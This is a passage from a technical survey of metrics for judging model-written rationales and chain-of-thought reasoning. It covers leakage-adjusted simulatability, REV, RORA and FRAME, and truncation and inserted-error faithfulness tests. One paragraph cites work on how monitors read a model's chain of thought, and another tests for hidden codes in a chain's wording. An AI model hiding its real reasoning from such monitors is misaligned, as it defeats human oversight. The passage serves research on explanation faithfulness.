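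Deliberately misleading text has a stronger effect. Rajani and colleagues rewrote the rationales for 50 questions to point to wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the baseline's 50%.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, found that training the classifier on generated rationales, so that it could learn how unreliable they are, didn't help. They used T5 on the five-option questions, and its accuracy with the question alone was 57.0%. Adding rationales from a generator trained on CoS-E lowered accuracy by 13.1 points. Rationales from a generator trained on ECQA, a later and more careful set of human rationales for the same questions, lowered it by 12.4.

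Sun and colleagues suspect that the generated text was too noisy. Another cause may be that the generator had already learned from the human rationales for the training questions, so the rationales it wrote for those questions were probably better than the ones it wrote for new questions. The classifier would then have learned to rely on text that was less reliable at test time. It had certainly learned to use rationales, since it scored 43.9% with generated CoS-E rationales but 76.7% with human ones.

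A good rationale can lower accuracy if the classifier wasn't trained with rationales. When Sun and colleagues gave human-written rationales from CoS-E to a model trained only on questions, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 46.1%. A negative score can therefore come from a fault in the rationale, in the generator's answer or in the classifier's training.

### Sufficiency: the rationale without the question

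To score the sufficiency of highlighted words, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measure how much of the model's confidence survives when it sees only the highlight. With $x$ as the full text, $x_h$ as the highlighted words and $\hat{y}$ as the model's answer for the full text,

$$\text{Suff}(x_h) = 1 - \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_h)\right)$$

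If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for a whole film review and 0.90 for the words "extraordinarily horrendous", the highlight scores 0.95.

The score depends heavily on the model. Carton and colleagues found that human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for much simpler ones on five of six datasets. Some scores were also high for no good reason. One model that looked for personal attacks in comments answered "no attack" even when it received no text, so an empty highlight on a harmless comment scored 0.97. They corrected for this by rescaling the score so that an empty input $\varnothing$ gets zero:

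$$\text{NormSuff}(x_h) = \frac{\text{Suff}(x_h) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}$$

Sufficiency makes sense when the task is to find evidence in a document, because the evidence is part of the input and a person can often label a review correctly from two words. Commonsense rationales work differently because people write them to go with the question.

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave T5 human rationales with and without the question. Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on e-SNLI, where the instructions had asked for self-contained explanations. On CoS-E, it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for the three-option questions and 12.2 for the five-option ones. A sufficiency test on CoS-E therefore gives a rationale a lower score for leaving out information that its reader would normally have.

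### Whether rationales still help newer classifiers

Most of these experiments used small models from 2018 to 2020. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of human rationales in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* They trained models to read pathology reports and identify where a cancer had started. Specialists had highlighted the words that justified the diagnosis, on average about 4% of a report. The researchers added 96,679 of these highlights as extra examples to a training set of 87,252 reports. At test time the models received only reports.

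Training with specialists' highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8% on one model and from 90.0% to 90.4% on another. Adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports instead gave 90.3% and 90.8%, so a hospital that wants accuracy would gain more from having its specialists label more reports. Keeping only the highlights with high sufficiency scores did not reliably help. When Metzner and colleagues removed the highlighted words from the training reports, the two models still scored 88.1% and 90.0% on full reports. The specialists had marked good evidence, but the rest of each report contained enough other clues.

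Training matters just as much when the classifier receives the rationale at test time. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) gave machine-written explanations to four small models that had been trained on such text and to three large language models that had not. On e-SNLI, the small models gained 8 to 19 points of accuracy on average, depending on which system wrote the explanations, and the large ones lost 7 to 16. Human explanations raised the large models' accuracy by about 15 points. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers told the generating models not to hint at the label, while a typical human explanation in e-SNLI comes close to stating it. On a set of health claims, human explanations lowered accuracy for two of the three large models.

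Rationales seem to be safer in worked examples, where they accompany questions other than the one the model has to answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that adding rationales to the examples in a prompt often improved classification, though the effect on mathematics varied from model to model. The gains are not dependable. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human rationales in prompts raised one Claude model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 18% and lowered another's by 24%. Its results for machine-written rationales were more consistent.

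Training a model to write a rationale before its answer can reduce its accuracy. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training on answers alone across 18 tasks. Training with rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of them but raised it by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets. Rationales generally helped more on harder tasks.

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from medical histories whether someone would develop dementia within five years. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who develops dementia above a random person who doesn't. Averaged over many training set-ups, models trained on labels alone scored 0.734, while models trained to write a rationale first scored 0.604.

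The order of the label and rationale mattered more than the quality of the rationales. Su and colleagues' Qwen3-8B scored 0.676 when trained to write the rationale first and 0.788 when trained to give the label first and then the same rationale, slightly above the 0.771 for labels alone. A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales as accurate, and worked examples with rationales in the same style improved predictions. The training rationales came from a model that had been given the outcome. At test time, the model trained to write the rationale first had to produce the same kind of text without the outcome, then base its prediction on that text. Sun and colleagues' classifiers had a similar problem, but here a single model both wrote the rationale and made the prediction.

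Prompting a model to reason, without extra training, has smaller effects. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) found in *TextReasoningBench* that a chain of thought typically raised larger models' accuracy on text classification by one to three points, while some more elaborate methods lowered accuracy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not make the models better at ignoring irrelevant passages planted in the questions.

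### What a gain in accuracy cannot show

A false rationale can raise accuracy. For example, "Hamburgers contain a chemical that makes friends enjoy themselves" is false, but it would lead a classifier to the answer "have fun" as surely as a sensible reason would.

A rationale can improve accuracy without adding any knowledge. For Sun and colleagues' study, one researcher sorted all 1,221 CoS-E rationales in the five-option validation set by hand and found that 88% supplied no background knowledge. Many gave away the answer. A classifier trained on CoS-E scored 96.3% with rationales that only leaked the answer, and 71.2% with the 59 that supplied knowledge without leaking it.

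However, knowledge can improve accuracy without revealing the answer. Sun and colleagues also used QuaRTz, a dataset that pairs each question with a general statement of this kind. One question is whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and its statement is that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. Training and testing with these statements raised accuracy from 70.9% to 81.5%.

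A classifier can also exploit the order of a rationale's sentences. ECQA rationales always explain why the correct option is right before explaining why the others are wrong. After training on a small share of them in their original order, a classifier scored 93.9% on rationales in that order but only 76.7% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences. Shuffling didn't change the content, so much of the gain had come from sentence order.

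Finally, a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the rationale describes how the model reached its answer. Human rationales produced the largest gains in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, and the people who wrote them had never seen T5. Using the model's own answer as the target doesn't solve this, because a rationale that only states the answer would get a perfect score.

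## Correcting for rationales that give the answer away

StrategyQA is a set of true-or-false questions that each take several facts to answer. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale is that Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. A classifier doesn't need these facts if the rationale is "The answer is True". In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained and tested a classifier with a sentence like that for every question. This raised its accuracy by 41 points over the question alone, compared with 14 points for human rationales.

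A rationale can leak the label without stating it. For example, "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" is a vacuous rationale because it combines the question and the answer into a statement and gives no reason. Such rationales raised accuracy by 38 points.

Throwing out every rationale that leaks the answer would leave very little to study, because Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human rationales in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI do so. They don't think leaking makes a rationale bad, since good explanations tend to do it too. In one of their examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The rationale "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" gives away the option "exhaustion", but it also connects the effort with the result. A fair score has to include the value of that connection and exclude the effect of the giveaway.

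### LAS: scoring leaking and non-leaking cases separately

In Hase and colleagues' metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), a simulator guesses the explained model's answer from the question alone, from the rationale alone and from both together. For case $i$, the gain $d_i$ is 1 if adding the rationale to the question turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it turns a right guess into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The case counts as leaking ($k_i = 1$) if the simulator guesses correctly from the rationale alone.

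One T5 model, the simulator, makes all three guesses. During training, Hase and colleagues hid either the question or the rationale from it at random. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on rationales and did poorly when given only the question, which would have made the gains look larger than they were.

LAS averages the gains within each group and then averages the two results. With $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ non-leaking cases,

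$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1} d_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0} d_i\right)$$

Suppose that eight of ten rationales leak. Two of the eight correct a wrong guess and the other six change nothing, so their mean gain is +0.25. One of the two non-leaking rationales turns a right guess into a wrong one and the other changes nothing, so their mean gain is −0.5. The plain average over all ten cases is $(2-1)/10 = +0.10$, which makes the rationales look helpful. LAS weights the two groups equally whatever their size, which gives $(0.25-0.5)/2 = -0.125$. A large number of leaking rationales therefore can't hide the misleading effect of the others.

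The correction changed the ranking of the systems that Hase and colleagues tested on the three-option version of CoS-E:

| Source of the rationales | Simulator's accuracy with the rationale (%) | LAS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| Generator writes a rationale for every option, then a classifier chooses | 88.5 | 10.3 |
| Generator writes one rationale, then a classifier chooses | 82.2 | 3.8 |
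| One network, rationale based on its answer | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| One network, rationale not based on its answer | 81.1 | −7.1 |

The network that based its rationales on its answers made those answers easier to predict than any other source of rationales did, including humans. But its leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is about zero, because its rationales mostly revealed the answers.

Equal weighting also makes the score unstable. In the ten-case example, if the one harmful non-leaking rationale had changed nothing, LAS would have risen from −0.125 to +0.125. A similar change to one of the leaking cases would have moved it by only 0.06. On e-SNLI, where the non-leaking group is tiny, one system's LAS on the development set was 2.7 with a margin of error of 8.6. Another system scored −15.8, then −5.6 and −4.7 when retrained with different random seeds. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa as the simulator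 lowered the human rationales' score from 4.3 to −1.1, a drop too large for the margins of error to explain.

If every rationale leaks, $n_0$ is zero and LAS is undefined. Jiang and colleagues found this with the rationale "The answer is True", and again when they added such a sentence to the end of each human rationale. The human rationales still contained all their facts, but they could no longer be scored with LAS.

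The test for leakage is also rough. With three options, a simulator would guess the answer from a blank rationale about a third of the time, and LAS would count those blanks as leaking. Hase and colleagues acted as the simulator themselves for 600 cases. They could guess the answer from the rationale alone in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as non-leaking. So many cases were misclassified in the smaller group, where each case has the most influence.

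They tried to train leakage away as well. With $\hat{y}$ as the explained model's answer and $p$ as the simulator's probability, they rewarded the model for rationales $z$ that raised

$$\alpha \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, z) - (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat{y} \mid z)$$

The first term rewards a rationale that helps predict the answer when combined with the question, and the second penalises one that gives the answer away on its own. In one system, the share of leaking rationales fell from 86% to 75%. But only one of the four changes in LAS with this method was statistically significant.

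### REV: comparing a rationale with a vacuous one

LAS scores only whether the simulator's guesses are right or wrong, so it can't detect when a rationale makes a correct simulator more confident. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses probabilities instead and measures how much a rationale adds to a vacuous one. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A useful rationale should tell the reader more, such as why cold matters.

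Their score is a form of conditional V-information. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message holds as much information as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it. V-information counts only what a chosen family of models, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract. It starts from the lowest average surprise that any model $f$ in the family can reach when it predicts the label $Y$ from the vacuous rationale $B$:

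$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(y \mid b)\right]$$

The information in the rationale $Z$ is the drop in surprise when the model reads it as well:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z, B)$$

In practice, Chen and colleagues trained two T5 models on human rationales and gold labels. One model, $g$, reads the rationale and the vacuous sentence, and the other, $g'$, reads only the vacuous sentence. For a single case,

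$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid z, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

For the hamburger question, the vacuous sentence is "While eating a hamburger with friends, people are trying to have fun." If $g'$ gives "have fun" a probability of 0.6 and the worker's sentence about having a good time raises it to 0.9, REV is $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6 = 0.41$. A rationale that lowered it to 0.3 would score −0.69, and one that left it at 0.6 would score zero. The label $y$ can be a wrong answer, so a rationale that strongly supports "indigestion" can also get a positive score.

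Average scores for human rationales were 1.39 on QuaRTz, 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. This order fits what people have found by reading the rationales: those in QuaRTz are general statements of knowledge, most in CoS-E provide no such knowledge, and many in e-SNLI follow a template such as "A implies B". Chen and colleagues had crowd workers rate four sources of ECQA rationales on 230 questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers, while LAS and the uncorrected accuracy difference, RQ, reversed the last two.

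A weakness of REV is that the vacuous sentence already contains the label. For a true-or-false question, "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" gives away the answer, so a rationale has almost no uncertainty left to remove. When Jiang and colleagues applied REV to StrategyQA, human rationales scored −0.038 and "The answer is True" scored 0.147. The human rationales distracted slightly from a sentence that had already given the answer, while stating the label outright removed the remaining doubt.

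Multiple-choice questions leave more uncertainty because REV's models receive neither the question nor the options, so they have to identify which words in the vacuous sentence are the answer. A rationale can help with that without explaining anything. Jiang and colleagues got a score of 0.436 by using the question itself as the rationale, while human rationales for ECQA scored 0.284 in their tests. The model can probably pick out the answer by comparing the question with the vacuous sentence and finding the words that are new.

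Chen and colleagues' own examples show the same problem, because a false sentence that repeats the right word can still score well. For a question about where to put a car near your house, a crowd worker's rationale explained that a driveway is a place near the house, and it got a REV score of 0.48. The sentence "Driveways are located in cars", from a database of general facts, scored 0.43. Such sentences did score lower on average, at 0.26 across 250 of them, against 1.14 for human rationales.

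### RORA: training an evaluator to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues went back to the question as the baseline and tried to remove the leak from the rationale. Ideally, they would divide each rationale into a leaking part $Z_L$ and the rest, then measure

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \setminus Z_L \to Y \mid X)$$

The two parts usually overlap in ordinary sentences, so their method, RORA, approximates this in three steps.

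The first step is to find the words that leak the label. A small model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone, and a standard technique called integrated gradients measures how much each word contributes to its predictions. Jiang and colleagues average these contributions over the whole dataset and mark the words above a threshold. They deliberately chose a weak model that can learn that "True" goes with true statements but can't follow an argument about people and horses, so the marked words should be shortcuts rather than parts of the reasoning.

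Next, a T5 model fills in the marked passages again, once for each possible label. "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False" in one copy of the dataset and stays the same in the other, while the gold label doesn't change in either. The facts about horses mostly stay the same, because T5 can predict them from the question whichever label it is given. Blanking out the marked words would be easier, but the blanks can also give clues. For instance, a gap before the main verb often means the missing word was a negation.

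In the third step, an evaluator trains on all the copies together. The word "True" is now attached to true and false statements alike, so it no longer predicts anything. The training loss also includes a penalty that discourages the evaluator from relying on features that work in one copy and fail in another:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{e}\left(\mathcal{L}^e + \lambda\left\|\nabla_{w}\,\mathcal{L}^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right\|^2\right)$$

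Here $e$ stands for a copy of the dataset, $\mathcal{L}^e$ for the prediction error on it, $\Phi$ for the evaluator's output and $w$ for a number that multiplies this output. If the evaluator could do better on one copy by being more confident, or on another by being less so, the gradient is large and so is the penalty. The final score is the average gain in log-probability over a second model, $p_0$, that sees only the question:

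$$\text{RORA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\Phi}(y \mid x, z) - \log p_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

The metrics give very different results on StrategyQA. Their scales differ, so the comparison to make is along each row:

| Metric | Human rationale | Human rationale plus leak | Vacuous sentence | Leak alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
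| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

RORA is the only metric that scores human rationales above both kinds of empty sentence, and adding a leak to a human rationale hardly changes the rationale's score. Without the three steps, the leak alone scores 0.673, almost the most that any rationale could add to an even guess between true and false ($\ln 2 = 0.693$). On ECQA, human rationales scored 1.30 with RORA, vacuous sentences 0.325 and pure leaks 0.025.

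Jiang and colleagues then had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5 Large write rationales for 229 StrategyQA questions with the answers supplied. Crowd workers judged whether each rationale supported the answer and how much it added beyond restating it. The workers' average ratings for the four models, in that order, were 2.69, 2.32, 1.16 and 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 3. RORA ranked the models the same way, with scores of 0.283, 0.253, 0.100 and 0.061, but so did RQ, so correcting for leakage was not necessary to get this ranking. The results for single rationales are better evidence for RORA. Its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the workers' ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV, though 0.36 is still too weak for judging one rationale at a time.

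RORA's scores depend on settings that someone has to choose. If the threshold for marking words is too high, vacuous sentences keep much of their score, and if $\lambda$ goes above about 100, every score falls towards zero. Also, a word such as "not" may predict "False" across a dataset and still be essential to a good rationale.

RORA does not check facts either. One of the machine-written rationales gives the length of the Great Wall of China as 1,948 km and concludes that the wall could connect the Dodgers, in Los Angeles, to the White Sox, in Chicago. The wall is many times longer than that, and the cities are about 2,800 km apart, so the rationale's figure would support the opposite conclusion.

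### Testing the metrics with FRAME

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) proposed three axioms for testing metrics of this kind. A good metric should give its highest score when the rationale is just the model's predicted label. Its score should change when the rationale's meaning changes, but not when the rationale is paraphrased. The score for the bare label should not depend on how well the model being explained does its task.

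They compared four designs, none of which corrects for leakage. One has pretrained simulators predict the gold label, as RQ does. Another has them predict the explained model's answer, as LAS does. The researchers' own proposal uses simulators with no pretraining, so that general knowledge can't affect the score. The last uses the explained model as its own simulator. These are the results for the three-option CoS-E questions:

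| Simulator | Accuracy with the bare label, relative to other rationales (higher is better) | Change in score when the meaning changes (higher is better) | Gap between the model's right and wrong answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, predicts gold label | 1.33 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| Pretrained, predicts model's answer | 1.33 | 15.1 | 23.2 |
| Not pretrained, predicts model's answer | 2.04 | 26.2 | 5.4 |
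| The explained model itself | 0.85 | 26.9 | 23.4 |

No design was best on all three axioms. The simulators without pretraining did best on the first and third, but a simulator that has never learned English can copy a label far more easily than it can follow a reason. Chan and colleagues' test with people points to the same concern. Five people predicted answers to 50 questions, once in plain English and once with every letter shifted by one place ("hello" became "ifmmp"), which was meant to imitate a lack of pretraining. Seeing the bare label raised accuracy by 52 points in plain English and by 72 points in the cipher. The cipher version is the better test by the first axiom, although its readers could hardly have understood a rationale.

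The first axiom also contradicts the purpose of REV and RORA, which should both give a bare label a score near zero. LAS is undefined if every rationale is a bare label. Chan and colleagues accept that the label reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and they recommend looking for measures other than consistency with the label. Their first axiom is a reasonable check on whether a metric detects support for an answer, but it should not be used to choose between metrics that try to detect reasons.

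The second axiom is more widely useful, but not in the form Chan and colleagues tested. They altered the bare label, a change that RORA is trained to ignore. A fairer test would alter the reason, for example from "people can ride horses" to "people cannot ride horses". Chen and colleagues came closer to this when they added increasing noise to the input of the model being explained until its rationales became nonsense. REV scores eventually fell, while LAS scores changed less, probably because the LAS simulator was trained on the damaged rationales and learned to predict from them.

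Chen and colleagues have some evidence on the third axiom from chains of thought that GPT-3 and LaMDA, two large models of the time, wrote for commonsense questions. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99. Within each model, scores were also similar for right and wrong answers. REV was therefore not just measuring accuracy, and a high score is no sign that the answer is correct.

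### Newer simulators and long chains of thought

Some researchers still train simulators for short explanations. Sun trains a separate simulator for each type of explanation, and another without explanations as a baseline, then compares them on the same test set. Others now prompt a large language model with a few examples instead of training a simulator. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found signs that such a model can rely on its prior knowledge of the task instead of the explanation. Hiding the class names makes this harder, but an explanation that only leaks the labels can then score well.

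LAS, REV and RORA are poorly suited to the long chains of thought that reasoning models write. Most such chains state the answer before they end, so LAS would put nearly every case in its leaking group. REV has trouble with any question without a list of options. For the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the vacuous sentence is "The perimeter of the triangle is 30 cm." Given that sentence, a model already assigns the answer a probability of 1, so no chain can score above zero.

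RORA would need a rewritten copy for every other possible perimeter. Even then, removing "30 cm" from the last line would not remove the leak, because the line before it adds 5, 12 and 13. Each step of a good derivation brings the reader closer to the answer, so no clear point separates the reasoning from the leak. Length is also an obstacle, because the small evaluators in REV and RORA learned from rationales of a few sentences. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared chains from 12 models, whose average lengths ranged from 686 tokens (pieces of words) to thousands, with one model averaging 5,716.

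V-information carries over better than the metrics built on it. A model computes its chain from the question, so the chain may add no information about the answer in the ordinary sense, but it can still help a reader who could not have done the computation. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses this to explain why a monitor with limited abilities may detect more from a model's chain than from its output, even though an ideal monitor would not.

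Newer measures follow the chain step by step, often without training an evaluator. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses a language model's own probabilities to estimate its uncertainty about the correct answer $Y$ after each step. The gain from step $k$ is

$$H(Y \mid X, Z_{\le k-1}) - H(Y \mid X, Z_{\le k})$$

where $Z_{\le k}$ is the chain up to that step. This locates the useful steps, but a step that simply announces the answer would also produce a large gain.

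The calculation has to use the correct answer. It is tempting to do without it and look only at whether the model becomes more certain, but *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives a counterexample. A model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two answers. Its first step is equally likely to raise the right answer to 0.9 or to lower it to 0.1. Either way the model becomes more certain, and its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The average change in the log-probability of the right answer is

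$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = -0.51$$

so by this measure the step does harm on average.

Another approach is to find where a chain first states the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut chains into ten parts and showed weaker models progressively more of each. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, when a weaker model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer. When it could continue the reasoning, 88% came before that point. The unfinished chains were therefore useful as reasoning, and a test that required an immediate answer would have missed most of their value.

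A rationale can also leak only part of the answer. On logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, 40% of the first successes under forced answering came before the chain had stated the full solution. But by the first success, the chain had already revealed 83% of the parts on average. A yes-or-no test for leakage would have missed many of these partial leaks.

Roytburg and colleagues used a similar method to check their scores, which measure how well weaker models do with unfinished chains. They recalculated the scores using only the text before the correct answer first appeared. The new ranking of the 12 models had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original, so leaks were not the main reason some models ranked above others. But the correlation was as low as 0.61 in one comparison, and a stable ranking doesn't show that the individual scores are free of leakage.

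Cutting a chain at the first mention of the answer can discard a lot of it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the correct answer appeared in the first fifth of 36.5% of chains when the model had not seen the answer, and 48.7% when it had. Some early mentions in the first group may be guesses that the model then checked, and the checking may be the part a reader needs. Chains written by a model that had seen the answer were shorter, but models trained on them scored lower on new problems and wrote longer chains without settling on an answer.

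## Removing, altering or transferring the rationale

LAS, REV and RORA measure what a separate reader can get from a rationale, but they don't show whether the model that wrote the rationale needed it. To test that, researchers change the rationale and have the same model answer again. They can delete it, cut it short, insert a mistake or replace it with another model's reasoning. In an early example from 2020, Latcinnik and Berant blanked out hypotheses that were only a few words long.

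### Cutting chains short and inserting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied these tests to chains of thought. They sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one algebra question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

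In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence, starting with no text, and asked for an answer each time. In the inserted-error test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In the Huhulian example, the second model changed 24% to 20%. The first model then reached 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

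Let $s(f)$ be the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only the first fraction $f$ of its chain. The score is the area over this curve:

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 s(f)\,df$$

An AOC of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer. For inserted mistakes, $f$ is the part of the chain before the mistake.

| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, inserted mistake | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
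|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other science tasks. A gain in accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one point but changed more answers than on any task except AQuA, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

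Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies on its chain of thought when it can't do the task without one. Consistent with this, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They gave four small models the same questions in eight languages and replaced one word of each chain with its antonym. On knowledge questions, this shifted the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less training text. On mathematics and logic questions, reliance on the chain did not rise in the same way as training text became scarcer. Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were valid, against 97% in English, so the Yoruba figure comes from a selected group.

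Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a chain of thought could help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not explain the gains. Paraphrasing the beginning of a chain barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. The dots result may not hold for models trained to use them. Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which such training let models solve problems they had previously failed.

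### What each outcome means

| Change to the text | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The model can reach this answer without the text | The text helped determine the answer, or the computation done while writing it did |
| Cut it short | The missing part was not needed | Something in the missing part mattered |
| Insert a mistake | The model ignored or corrected the mistake | The model used the altered text, or the unusual text disrupted it |
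| Use another model's text | Both texts lead to the same answer, or the model ignores them | The answer depends on which text the model reads |

If a model gives the same answer after its rationale is deleted, it did not need the rationale to reach that answer, but the rationale may still describe its reasoning correctly. The model could do a calculation internally and then write out the same steps. Lanham and colleagues accept this and treat their tests as ways to rule out particular failures, not as proof of faithfulness.

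Redundancy also complicates deletion tests, because removing a step may leave the answer unchanged even if that step contributed to it. Barez and colleagues point out that a model asked for $\sqrt{144}$ may recall that $12 \times 12 = 144$ and also run a procedure for finding square roots. If an experimenter deletes the line about $12 \times 12$, the procedure still gives 12.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited chain may be text the model would never have written, which alone may cause it to go wrong. A placebo edit changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so if a model's answers also change after one, the editing itself is causing some of the changes. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes such an edit alongside one that changes an intermediate value.

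The same protocol covers chains that led to wrong answers. Many studies drop these chains to separate faulty reasoning from failure at the task, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes testing only correctly answered cases as standard practice. But this filter removes the cases that matter for error diagnosis, and a model may use its text differently when it answers incorrectly.

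The position of the answer can also distort the results. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of 300 such solutions, which lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the answer line and then corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell by 4 points. The final steps had seemed essential mainly because they contained the answer.

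Garcia then gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Accuracy dropped to zero or nearly zero in models with about seven billion parameters, while Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. For future studies, Garcia recommends asking each question without a chain, recording where the chain states the answer, and corrupting every part of the chain in turn.

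### Edits with a predictable result

An inserted mistake is more informative if the experimenter can calculate what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which the written steps fully determine the answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each weighted criterion true or false and adding up the points. Changing a criterion from true to false should therefore lower the grade by a known amount.

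Let $m_i$ be the model's written steps in case $i$, $C(m_i)$ the answer they imply and $\hat{y}_i$ the answer the model gives. With a star for the edited steps and the new answer, the score is the share of the $N$ cases that pass both before and after the edit:

$$F_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i)=\hat{y}_i \;\text{ and }\; C(m_i^{\star})=\hat{y}_i^{\star}\right]$$

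On three of the four tasks, this score was on average 18 to 23 points below the share of cases that passed before the edit. The gap was largest for Qwen3-235B on the task of tracing a short computer program. Its answers matched its own traces 74% of the time, but it passed both checks only 16% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the result without the altered trace. For Llama-3.1 70B, the gap was only six points on the grading task, where the answer comes from adding up the criteria.

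Most models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, so a teacher who fixes a wrong criterion can't count on the model to fix the grade. When Somov and colleagues had models pass the steps to an external tool that calculated the answer, most of the problem disappeared, which suggests that some of the failures came from models struggling with the calculation.

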